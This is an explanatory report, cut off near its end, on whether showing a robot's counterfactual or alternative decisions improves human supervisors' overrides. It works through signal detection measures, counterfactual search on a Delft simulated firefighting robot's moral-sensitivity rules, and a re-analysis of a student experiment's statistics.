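# Does showing a robot's alternative decisions improve human supervision?

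## Supervising a robot and judging whether it is done well

In supervisory control, a machine chooses and carries out its own actions while a person, the supervisor, monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. Search robots, warehouse vehicles and autopilots all work this way to some degree. Supervisors override the machine when they reject its decision or make the decision themselves. Some robots give a reason for their decisions, and the reason may include an alternative, which is either the facts that would have led the robot to decide otherwise or another plan it could have followed. Showing these alternatives is meant to help supervisors override more wisely. Testing whether it does takes more than counting overrides, because a change in how often people override is weak evidence of whether they do it well.

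In an invented case, an earthquake has damaged an office building, and a search robot stands in the ground-floor hall. Someone lies injured on the floor above. The robot could get there in two minutes by the stairs or in six by a ramp at the far end of the building. It has chosen the ramp and will set off in fifteen seconds unless the supervisor, who sits in a van outside with a map and a camera feed, presses a button to send it up the stairs. Beside the button, one line on the screen gives the robot's estimate that the stairs have an 82 percent chance of holding.

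That may be a good reason, or it may come from dust on a sensor, in which case the injured person waits four extra minutes for nothing. The supervisor has no time to redo the estimate and can only judge whether to believe it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, splits this job into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what can be done about it. Intervention means having the opportunity, ability and resources to stop the system or change its output. In the van, the line of text is for monitoring and the button is for intervention. An explanation can only help with monitoring, so it doesn't help a supervisor who spots the mistake in the sixteenth second, when it is too late to intervene.

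### Relying on a machine too much or too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two mistakes people make in relying on automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor a machine badly and miss its failures. Disuse is under-reliance, when people neglect a machine that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who have to run it.

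Parasuraman and Riley argue that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in one check out of a thousand, and an alarm catches it every time but also sounds in 5 percent of the healthy cases. A thousand checks then produce one true alarm and about fifty false ones. People may reasonably learn to ignore that alarm, but they will then ignore the true one too. Parasuraman and Riley complained that designers often set the balance between false alarms and missed faults without considering how rare the fault is. The same problem arises below, where the supervisor takes the role of the alarm.

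*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of people trusting automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. In some paper mills, workers rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

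Their review also introduced a distinction between trust and reliance that a lot of later work blurs. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as a supervisor letting the robot's decision stand. According to Lee and See, beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions and then behaviour, but workload, confidence in one's own skill and lack of time can interfere along the way. The supervisor in the van may distrust the robot deeply and still let it take the ramp because the fifteen seconds ran out. A questionnaire would then accurately record distrust, even though the robot's log accurately recorded reliance.

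So people's answers about trust cannot replace a record of what they did. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated a system they had used. Those who trusted their system more were also more convinced that they trusted it by the right amount (a standardised coefficient of 0.63). People who trust a bad system too much would presumably feel just as sure. The survey did not measure how well the systems performed, so, as Rehman acknowledges, it cannot show whether anyone's reliance was appropriate.

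Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. Supervision needs more than a good match on average. If a robot is right 80 percent of the time, a supervisor who gives each decision an 80 percent chance of being right is calibrated on average but can't tell which decisions to override. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions of the machine. For example, someone might trust the robot's map but doubt its judgement of staircases. A supervisor needs calibrated reliance, which here means letting each right decision stand and overriding each wrong one.

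Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, works against good supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among several reasons why oversight fails. People who must approve one request after another stop reading what they approve. The system produces material faster than anyone can review it. People agree more readily with a decision they see before forming their own. Long use of automation also erodes the skill that supervisors need when it fails, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. This is a position paper about software agents, and part of its evidence is self-reports by programmers, so not all of it applies to someone watching one robot. The point about seeing the decision first surely does, because the screen in the van shows "ramp" before the supervisor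 has thought about routes.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) raises a more basic worry. People often build these systems because human judgement is not good enough, then rely on that same judgement to catch the systems' mistakes. If the robot is better than a person at judging staircases, a supervisor who overrides it on a hunch will usually make things worse. To improve on the robot's decisions, the supervisor must have information the robot lacks, or know where it tends to go wrong.

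European law still relies on supervisors. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Machinery, including many robots, will get matching requirements through the separate Machinery Regulation by the August 2028 date. Article 14 refers to "interpretation tools and methods" but does not specify which ones.

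### Five explanations of one decision

There are quite a few to choose from. Suppose the search robot follows a simple rule: it takes the fastest route on which every part has at least a 90 percent chance of holding. The facts about the situation that the robot has to hand are its feature values. Here they are the estimate for the stairs (82 percent), the estimate for the ramp (97 percent), the two travel times and the battery charge. From the same rule and the same feature values, a designer could put any of these on the screen:

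| Kind of explanation | What the supervisor would read |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Stair estimate: +0.8 toward the ramp. Travel time: −0.3. Battery: 0. |
| General rule | The robot takes the fastest route on which every part has at least a 90 percent chance of holding. |
| Consequence explanation | Ramp: arrival in six minutes, 3 percent chance of a fall. Stairs: arrival in two minutes, 18 percent chance of a fall. |
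| Counterfactual explanation | If the stair estimate had been 90 percent instead of 82, the robot would have taken the stairs. |
| Plan comparison | Ramp plan: hall, ramp, upper corridor; six minutes; weakest part 97 percent. Stairs plan: hall, stairs; two minutes; weakest part 82 percent, below the limit of 90. |

A feature attribution shows how much each feature value pushed the decision, and in which direction. It usefully draws the supervisor's attention to the stair estimate, but it does not show how close the decision was. The general rule is the only one of the five that the supervisor can reuse for the next decision. It also requires the most work, because the supervisor still has to look up the current values and apply the rule under time pressure.

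A consequence explanation lists what may follow from each option. It shows the tradeoff between four minutes and a risk of losing the robot. It does little to explain why the robot chose its route, because the same text could appear whichever route the robot had picked.

Counterfactual explanations and plan comparisons are both contrastive explanations, meaning they explain why the robot did one thing rather than a specified alternative, called the foil (here, the stairs). A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision, while a plan comparison compares the chosen plan with an alternative under the same facts, in the same building on the same afternoon. The counterfactual explanation is short and shows the margin, which here is eight percentage points. But several different changes could have changed the decision, and a program has to search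 for one worth showing.

None of the five explanations shows whether the feature values are true. If dust has lowered the stair estimate and the stairs are sound, all five follow from a false number. A supervisor who can see on the camera feed that the stairs are intact will benefit from an explanation that draws attention to that number, as the attribution and the counterfactual both do. If the estimate is accurate but the rule is wrong, because a 90 percent limit makes little sense when someone upstairs is bleeding, the attribution is nearly useless. The consequence explanation is then the most likely to prompt an override, because it shows four minutes of bleeding next to the possible loss of a machine. In theory, the best explanation therefore depends on which mistakes the robot makes. This fits earlier findings reviewed by Rehman that explanations help mainly where they let people verify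 the output, and that they can raise confidence without raising accuracy.

### Why people ask for a contrast

The argument for showing a foil comes from philosophy. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that explaining an event means giving its cause, and understanding it means knowing more of its causal history. But an event has many causes, and not all of them explain it. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, for example, but normally only the spark explains it.

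In a later paper, *Making a Difference*, Lipton traces part of this to the question being asked. Many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and the second half determines which cause will do as an answer. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine rather than another country that had the same drought. India's failure to store food may explain that. On Lipton's difference model, one explains a contrast by finding a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil (the "that" in the question). Smith's untreated syphilis is a good explanation of why he, rather than Jones, developed paresis (a late effect of syphilis) only if Jones did not have untreated syphilis too.

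Lipton was improving on a proposal by the philosopher David Lewis, who had suggested citing a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lewis explained why he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing Monash's invitation. Lipton replied that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still meet the condition, because it could not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice.

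Suppose a supervisor asks the robot why it took the ramp rather than the stairs. The robot could truthfully answer that someone lies injured on the upper floor, but the injury would be a cause of its taking either route, so it does not answer the question. The robot's low estimate for the stairs explains why it chose the ramp. If the supervisor instead wants to know why the robot is going up at all, rather than waiting for the human rescue team, the injured person explains the choice and the stair estimate is irrelevant.

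Lipton admitted that the difference model works well only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. The robot has made only one decision, and the foil never happened. He thought that in such cases people want to know what would have been different earlier if the event had not occurred, and that these backward counterfactuals tend to be vague. If the match had not lit, perhaps nobody struck it, or perhaps it was damp. With a robot, one can rerun the rule on other feature values and see what it would have decided. The vagueness remains in another form, because many different sets of values would have sent the robot up the stairs, and the word "otherwise" doesn't specify which.

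The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this material into AI with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four findings from them. The best known is that people ask why an event P happened instead of some Q, rather than simply why P happened. Miller also found that people expect one or two selected causes rather than a complete list, and that citing causes works better than citing probabilities. The fourth finding is that explaining is social, because explainers fit the explanation to what the other person seems to believe. By these standards, the line on the screen in the van is a poor explanation, and "The third step has cracked" would probably work better than "82 percent".

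People who ask why something happened often leave the foil unstated. *Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who opened the window because he was hot. That answer doesn't help someone who wanted to know why Mr Jones opened it when Mr Smith, in the same room, did not. The paper also follows Lipton in presenting contrast as an opportunity, because answering a contrastive question requires knowing only the difference between two cases, not every cause of either. An explanation that takes less computing and less reading sounds ideal for a fifteen-second decision.

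*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts the general claim that causal explanations are always contrastive, and holds that traditional theories could handle the contrast even if they were. People also ask robots more varied questions than the theory might suggest. In the dataset behind *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), the largest category of questions is about details of what happened during the robot's task, and the next largest is about what the robot can do. Why-questions are also common, and some of them state no explicit contrast. This is consistent with Miller's claim, which is about why-questions and allows the alternative to be left unstated, but a supervisor may often want a plain fact more than a reason.

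Evidence about how people explain things to each other shows what they ask for and which answers they accept, but a supervisor can be satisfied with a good explanation of a wrong decision. Counterfactual explanations were also first meant for a different reader. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) recounts how the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed them for lay people affected by algorithmic decisions. Someone refused a loan takes the bank's rule as given and wants to know what to change, whereas a supervisor needs to know whether the decision is wrong. The same explanation might serve both, but that is a hypothesis to test. The supervisor's foil, the alternative they have in mind, also has to be guessed. A supervisor who is thinking about the human rescue team gets little from a comparison with the stairs.

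### Better overrides and merely different ones

Testing the hypothesis requires a score for how well a supervisor tells wrong decisions from right ones, separate from how readily the supervisor overrides. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, provides one. Here, a wrong decision is the signal and an override is the response. The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that the supervisor overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right decisions overridden.

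The theory assumes that each decision leaves the supervisor with some impression of how wrong it looks. Impressions of right decisions form one bell curve, and impressions of wrong decisions form a second curve of the same width, further along the scale. The supervisor overrides whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Two formulas recover this picture from the two rates:

- d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
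- c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.10) is −1.28 and z(0.70) is 0.52. D-prime measures discrimination as the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. At a d-prime of zero, the supervisor does no better than chance. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the supervisor is reluctant to override and negative when the supervisor is eager to.

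Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and three supervisors each watch all 100.

| Supervisor | Wrong decisions overridden (of 20) | Right decisions overridden (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.0375 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| C | 14 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.56 |

For A, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d-prime is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 and c is −(0 − 1.28)/2 = 0.64.

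Suppose supervisor A worked without explanations and supervisor B with them. Overrides fall from 18 to 9, so in this invented case explanations do make people accept more of the robot's decisions. But B is no better than A at telling wrong decisions from right ones, and simply waits for a stronger impression before acting. That caution alone explains why 67 percent of B's overrides hit a wrong decision, against 56 percent of A's, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that B has better judgment. Supervisor C catches four more of the robot's mistakes than A and makes half as many needless overrides, but a study that only counted overrides would find no effect, because A and C both override 18 times.

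Whether B's caution is a bad thing depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If overriding a wrong decision always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it, the robot alone ends up with 20 wrong outcomes, A with 18, B with 17 and C with 10, so B does slightly better than A. But if a missed error counts five times as much as a needless override, the weighted totals are 58 for A, 73 for B and 34 for C.

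According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, how good the discrimination is, and the ratio of harms to benefits. If right decisions are four times as common as wrong ones and both mistakes are equally harmful, the best c for someone with A's discrimination is the natural logarithm of 4 divided by 1.28, or about 1.08, which is close to B's current threshold. If missing an error is five times as harmful as overriding a right decision, the 4 becomes 0.8 and the best c drops to about −0.17. A supervisor with that threshold would override roughly 16 of the 20 wrong decisions and 26 of the 80 right ones. Anyone who saw only the total of about 42 overrides would think the supervisor was extremely distrustful.

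*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who take advice from an AI and gets a compatible result: accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. In that paper a negative c means readiness to accept advice, but here it means readiness to override.

Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports the kind of shift that separates A from B. In its word-puzzle experiment, AI recommendations moved people's criterion, but their accuracy and discrimination did not differ significantly from those of people without AI.

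This method requires someone to know which decisions were wrong. Experimenters can plant errors, but they then also choose how common errors are, and a supervisor who sees errors in half of the decisions may set a different threshold from one who sees them in one of every fifty. In the damaged building, nobody would ever learn whether the stairs would have held. When a decision depends on values, such as whom to rescue first, there may be no agreed right answer, and hits and false alarms then can't be defined.

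The d-prime estimates are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. By a standard approximation, their standard errors are about 0.34 for A and 0.38 for C. The difference of 0.89 between A and C is about 1.75 times its own standard error, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. With one supervisor each and a hundred decisions, even a difference this large would not be established. Most of the noise comes from the hit rates, which are based on only 20 wrong decisions.

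## Finding what would have changed the robot's decision

A program has to compute a counterfactual explanation before anyone can test it on a supervisor. For the robot choosing between the stairs and the ramp, this took one subtraction because only one estimate had fallen short of a limit. Most rules weigh several feature values together, so the program has to search for the counterfactual. A simulated firefighting robot from Delft University of Technology is a good example of this because its makers published the rule with every coefficient.

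### The Delft robot and its score

The robot works on a flat map of 14 offices, some of them on fire, with injured people trapped inside. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, modelled the task on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with its firefighting robot. The supervisor reads the robot's messages in a chat window and answers with buttons. At the start, the building is 150 game minutes from collapse. Each game minute lasts six seconds, so a session takes at most 15 minutes.

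Four kinds of decision come up:

- whether to go on searching for victims or switch to fighting the fires
- whether to extinguish the fire first or evacuate first, when the robot finds mildly injured people in a burning office
- whether to send in firefighters to look for the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim

Before each of these, the robot decides whether it or the supervisor will make the decision, which is called decision allocation. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) argue that humans have to answer for what a robot does because it has no legal position. Humans should therefore make the decisions that can affect someone's welfare, rights or values, and the robot can relieve them of the rest. The robot predicts how morally sensitive a situation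 is on a scale from 0 to 6 and hands the decision to the supervisor when the score exceeds a threshold. The supervisor can override the allocation in either direction.

The score predicts how people would rate a situation's moral sensitivity. Expert firefighters first named the features they considered most important for each kind of decision. Then 54 people rated the moral sensitivity of two versions of each situation. They also had to describe what would have changed their ratings. Someone who had rated a situation below 2, for example, had to describe what would have put it above 4. Eight ratings from each of 54 people make only 432, so most of the 1,153 ratings in the data presumably came from these altered situations. Verhagen and colleagues fitted a separate linear regression for each kind of decision.

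The threshold comes from the same survey. Raters reported how comfortable they would be with the robot making each decision, from −3 to +3, and on the fitted line comfort turned negative at a sensitivity of 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues took this as the appropriate threshold and then built two robots that deviate from it. One hands over decisions that score above 3.5, so it involves the supervisor more, and the other hands over only those above 5.0. They concede that no ground truth exists for when a robot should hand over a moral decision. An average comfort of zero among 54 people is a reasonable threshold, but another group of raters could easily have moved it by a few tenths, and a smaller shift than that would change the outcome in some of the cases below.

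### Working one rule by hand

For the choice between extinguishing and evacuating, the rule is:

M = 2.20 + 0.31 × victims − 0.41 (if smoke spreads at normal speed) − 2.22 (if smoke spreads slowly) + 1.73 (if the fire source is unknown)

Suppose the robot finds one victim, the smoke is spreading fast and the team knows where the fire started. Fast smoke and a known source are the baseline conditions, so they add nothing to the score. The score is 2.20 + 0.31 = 2.51, which is below both thresholds, so either robot decides for itself. What would have made the robot hand the decision to the supervisor?

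Breadth-first search answers this by trying small changes before large ones. The program changes one feature value at a time and recomputes the score after each change. If none of these single changes flips the allocation, it tries every pair of changes, then every set of three, and stops at the first success. Because it exhausts each round before starting the next, no successful answer with fewer changes can have escaped it. These are some of the cases it would meet:

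| Change from the actual situation | Score | Who decides at threshold 3.5 | Who decides at threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | Robot | Robot |
| Normal smoke | 2.10 | Robot | Robot |
| Slow smoke | 0.29 | Robot | Robot |
| Four victims | 3.44 | Robot | Robot |
| Five victims | 3.75 | Supervisor | Robot |
| Source unknown | 4.24 | Supervisor | Robot |
| Ten victims | 5.30 | Supervisor | Supervisor |
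| Source unknown and four victims | 5.17 | Supervisor | Supervisor |

Either an unknown source or five victims would be enough to change the robot's decision at the lower threshold, but not at 5.0. The counterfactual explanation for the same situation under the same formula therefore depends on where the designer set the threshold, and a supervisor who moves between robots with different thresholds has to relearn what counts as a close decision.

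In *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Wu (2024) added such a search to the robot. The robot already displayed a chart of how much each feature value (Wu's term is "allocations of variables") contributed to the score, and Wu put the changed values next to it. The display didn't show the decision those values would have led to, so the supervisor had to work out that "source unknown" meant "then you would have decided". In *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time influence human supervision...*, a sister project on the same code, Ibanez (2024) gives the threshold as 4.1. At that threshold, an unknown source still changes who decides, but it takes seven victims to do the same.

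The search is unnecessary for a rule this small. With three smoke speeds, two states of knowledge about the source and at most eleven victims, as in the student projects, there are 66 possible situations, and a computer can score them all instantly. Pandeva (2024) did something similar in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, another of the student projects, trying values across the range of every feature to write general statements about the robot. Searching becomes necessary when a model has too many inputs to list, or inputs that vary continuously.

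### What counts as the smallest change

The general recipe comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. An ideal counterfactual, on their definition, alters the values as little as possible while still producing a different output. They find it by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual case, x′ the altered one, f the model, and y′ the output that the altered case should produce. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second, d, is the distance between the two cases. The program repeats the minimisation with an increasing weight λ until the model's output for the altered case is close enough to y′. The method doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of the model, so it also works on neural networks.

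The answer depends heavily on the choice of distance, d. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student, with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0, the network predicted a result slightly above the mean. They used three distances to find the closest inputs that would have made this prediction exactly average. Ordinary squared distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Rescaling each feature by how much it varies among students gave 3.0 and 34.0. A third distance left the grade average unchanged and lowered only the exam score, to 34.0.

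They recommend the third distance as a first choice. It adds up the absolute changes, dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical value lies from the median. Large changes in a feature that varies a lot therefore count for little, and the answers tend to change few features.

The Delft rule has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the size of a change is the number of features that differ, the smallest change at threshold 5.0 is ten victims instead of one, because only one feature differs. If each additional victim counts as a step, that change takes nine steps, and the smallest change is "source unknown and four victims", which takes four. Wu describes the goal as the "next best combination", and Wu's poster, *Contrastive explanations for firefighting robots*, refers to "minimal changes", but neither specifies what one step is, and breadth-first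 search guarantees the fewest steps only after somebody has decided that.

At a threshold of 3.5, the nearest alternative also depends on how distances are scaled. Suppose changing the source from known to unknown counts as a distance of 1, and victim numbers typically lie one away from their median. Four extra victims then count as a distance of 4, so the unknown source is the nearer alternative. If victim numbers typically lie five away from the median, four extra victims count as only 0.8 and become the nearer alternative. These spreads are invented, but a designer has to pick some figure, and the supervisor will never see it.

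One argument for counting features is that simple explanations are better. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022) prefers changing a few features a lot to changing many slightly for this reason. "Ten victims" is quick to read, but it is far-fetched that ten of the building's eleven victims would be in one burning office. A supervisor could reasonably conclude that the robot would never hand over this kind of decision.

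### More than one answer

Even with a fixed distance measure, ties are common. At threshold 3.5, "source unknown" and "five victims" each change exactly one feature, and either would have changed the decision, but they draw attention to different things. A program that stops at the first change that works will show whichever one it tried first, so the order of a list in the code can determine what the supervisor thinks about.

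One response is to keep several answers instead of choosing one. *P²CE* (2026) measures several kinds of distance and keeps an answer unless another is at least as close on every measure and closer on at least one. At threshold 5.0, "ten victims" changes one feature but adds nine victims, whereas "source unknown and four victims" changes two features and adds three. Both stay because each is closer on one measure. "Source unknown and five victims" is dropped because the version with four victims changes the same number of features and adds fewer victims. Wachter and colleagues also thought that several varied counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one. However, several answers take longer to read, and a supervisor has little time.

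A supervisor shown only one answer, such as "if the fire source had been unknown, you would have decided," may wrongly conclude that the number of victims made no difference, when each victim counted for 0.31 points. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about race. If a counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the decision was independent of it.

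### Answers that could not happen, or that nobody can use

A search based only on the formula can produce nonsensical results. In the law school example, race was coded as either 0 or 1, but the first search suggested a race of 0.3 for one student. Another student would have needed a grade average of −1.6. Wachter and colleagues solved the first problem by running the search with race held at each code in turn and keeping the closer result. More generally, a designer can restrict the search to cases that obey rules about the domain, as *PACE* (2026) does.

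In the Delft task, the survey showed raters the extinguish-or-evacuate decision with one or three victims. If a cautious designer capped the search at three victims, the highest possible score would be 2.20 + 0.93 + 1.73 = 4.86. The robot with the threshold of 5.0 would then have no counterfactual to offer. The accurate message would be that it always makes this decision itself when there are three victims or fewer, which is arguably the most useful thing a supervisor could learn about it.

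Some answers are possible but trivial. When the choice is between searching and firefighting, the score never exceeds about 1.1 if the building is empty, and never falls below 4.1 if people are or may be inside. With a threshold of 3.5, the only change that would give this decision to the robot is emptying the building, which requires finishing the rescue.

Other answers reveal an oddity in the rule's formula for locating the fire source, where one victim adds 3.76 points but several add only 3.26. With 110 minutes left and the temperature close to the safety threshold, the score is 5.14 for one victim and 4.64 for several. At threshold 5.0, a correct counterfactual would read: "If there had been several victims instead of one, the robot would have decided itself." A supervisor who saw that message would have good reason to doubt the rule. The game's supervisors wouldn't see it, because the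 game raises this question only once, with about 120 minutes left, when both scores are under 5.0.

Researchers usually require a counterfactual to be actionable. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists this among the common requirements and takes it to exclude changes to features that cannot change. This requirement suits someone refused a loan better than it suits a supervisor. The team cannot unlearn where the fire started, so "if the source had been unknown" is not actionable. But the supervisor still learns from it that the allocation depends on the robot having found the true source, and can act on that if they have seen smoke coming from somewhere else.

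### Forecasting when the robot will hand over

Sometimes the unchangeable feature is the most useful one, because it will change by itself. The rule for sending in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim is:

M = 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes to collapse − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety threshold) − 0.48 (if the victim is close to the fire source)

For a building with 80 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source, the score is 6.47 − 0.050 × 80 = 2.47, so a robot with a threshold of 3.5 decides for itself. It would hand over the decision once 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes exceeded 3.5, which happens below about 59 minutes. From the explanation "If fewer than 59 minutes had remained, you would have decided", the supervisor can learn why the robot made this decision and can expect to be handed rescues of this kind in about 21 game minutes, or a little over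 two real minutes.

The forecast holds only if nothing else changes, but in the Delft game the temperature changes too. It starts close to the safety threshold and passes it with 50 minutes left, so the combination of 80 minutes and a high temperature never occurs there. The formula has no separate term for "close to the threshold". If the robot treats it as below the threshold, the score with 80 minutes left is 0.56, and a search that changes only the time finds that the robot would hand over once less than about 21 minutes remain. But the temperature term disappears at 50 minutes, the score jumps to 3.97, and the robot hands over then. A supervisor who relied on the message would expect the handover 29 game minutes too late, which is almost three minutes of a fifteen-minute session.

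Love, Andriella and Alenyà avoid this sort of error in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) by searching a causal model. A causal model is a diagram of which variables influence which, with a formula for each. To test a change, their program sets one variable to a new value and recalculates every variable that depends on it. In the Delft game, it would set the time to 50 minutes, find that the temperature had risen too, and report the right moment. This method needs more knowledge than the formula contains, because somebody has to supply the link between time and temperature.

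Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided causal models because they wanted people to be able to check their data for mistakes, and a mistake in one value need not affect the others. The same reasoning applies to a supervisor checking a robot's sensor readings. If a faulty sensor reports a high temperature, the building doesn't become any closer to collapse. A supervisor who wants to know whether the decision would change if that reading were wrong should therefore get an answer that changes only the reading, even if the resulting combination of values could never occur in a real fire. Forecasting needs the causal links, so one message may not be able to serve both purposes.

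*RACCER* (2023) offers a third kind of search, suited to changes that the team itself can make. Designed for agents that learn by trial and error, it looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the agent would choose differently. It also simulates each sequence repeatedly to estimate how reliably it reaches that state. This method would suit one case in the Delft game. With 25 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant victim, the rescue score is 5.22 and both robots hand the decision over. If the team has put out more than 80 percent of the fires by then, the temperature is back near the safety threshold. If "close" is read as before, the score is then 3.31 and both robots decide for themselves. Knowing this could help a supervisor choose between searching and firefighting earlier in the game.

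### Who decides and what the robot does

All of these counterfactuals explain the decision allocation, but not whether the robot will extinguish or evacuate, which is probably what a supervisor watching a fire most wants to know. Love and colleagues give an example that does explain an action. A robot ends a memory exercise because the user's frustration is at 0.8, and it would have repeated the sequence if frustration had been 0.7 or lower. This explanation compares the robot's action with another action, whereas Wu's counterfactuals compare one decision-maker with another.

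The Delft robot chooses its actions by a separate set of guidelines. In the raters' survey, the firefighting guideline is to extinguish the fire before rescuing victims, though evacuating first may be necessary if the source is unknown and smoke spreads fast. The number of victims does not affect this recommendation. With one victim, fast smoke and a known source, changing the source to unknown would alter both who decides (at threshold 3.5) and the recommended action, while changing the number of victims to five would alter only who decides. A supervisor who took the message about five victims as a reason for extinguishing first would misunderstand it.

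The difference also affects what counts as a good override. In their 2024 paper, Verhagen and colleagues propose scoring these overrides with signal detection theory, where the signal is a morally sensitive decision that the robot wrongly keeps. The supervisor scores a hit by taking the decision back and a miss by leaving it with the robot. Suppose the robot with the threshold of 5.0 finds one victim, fast smoke and an unknown source. The score is 4.24, so the robot keeps the decision, although by the 4.2 standard it should have handed it over. Following the guideline, it will probably evacuate first. If the supervisor agrees with evacuating first and does nothing, that counts as a miss even though the action was sensible.

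## Experiments with a simulated firefighting robot

Wu tested the counterfactual feature values with 40 university students recruited through personal contacts. None was a firefighter, and 37 were between 18 and 24. Half saw only the robot's usual chart of feature contributions, and the other half saw the same chart with the counterfactual values added. Everyone played one game and answered questionnaires before and after it. The whole session took about half an hour.

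The two halves of the trust questionnaire measure capacity trust (whether the robot seems reliable and capable) and moral trust (whether it seems ethical and sincere). People also answered questions about how satisfied they were with the explanations. The software counted how often each supervisor overrode the robot's decision allocation. The override rate is this count divided by the number of allocations.

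| Measure | Chart only (20 people) | Chart and counterfactual values (20 people) | Welch t | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust (up to 7) | 5.38 (0.76) | 5.82 (0.67) | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Moral trust (up to 7) | 5.05 (2.04) | 5.39 (0.66) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.89 (0.56) | 3.59 (0.40) | −1.95 | 0.06 |
| Override rate | 0.06 (0.09) | 0.016 (0.04) | −2.00 | 0.06 |

The means and standard deviations (in brackets) are Wu's. The last two columns are this report's calculations from those published figures, using Welch's test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally.

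In Wu's own analysis, the only significant difference was that the counterfactual group had higher capacity trust (p = 0.029). Wu also noted that this group seemed less satisfied and overrode the robot less often (1.6 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent), but neither difference was significant.

### Checking the analysis

The significant result comes from a test that doesn't suit the experiment. Wu used Wilcoxon tests, which work with ranks instead of averages and come in two versions. The version for independent groups ranks all 40 people together. The paired version ranks the differences within pairs, such as one person's measurements before and after a treatment. Wu's groups contained different people, so the version for independent groups was the right one, but the published numbers fit the paired version.

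The comparison of ages indicates that Wu used the paired version of the Wilcoxon test. In Wu's study, one person in the baseline group and two in the counterfactual group were over 24. For two groups of 20 with nearly the same ages, the independent version gives a test statistic, W, close to 200. Pandeva, whose two groups had one older person each, reports exactly 200. Wu reports a W of 0 with a p-value of 0.32, which is what the paired version gives when only one of the 20 pairs differs.

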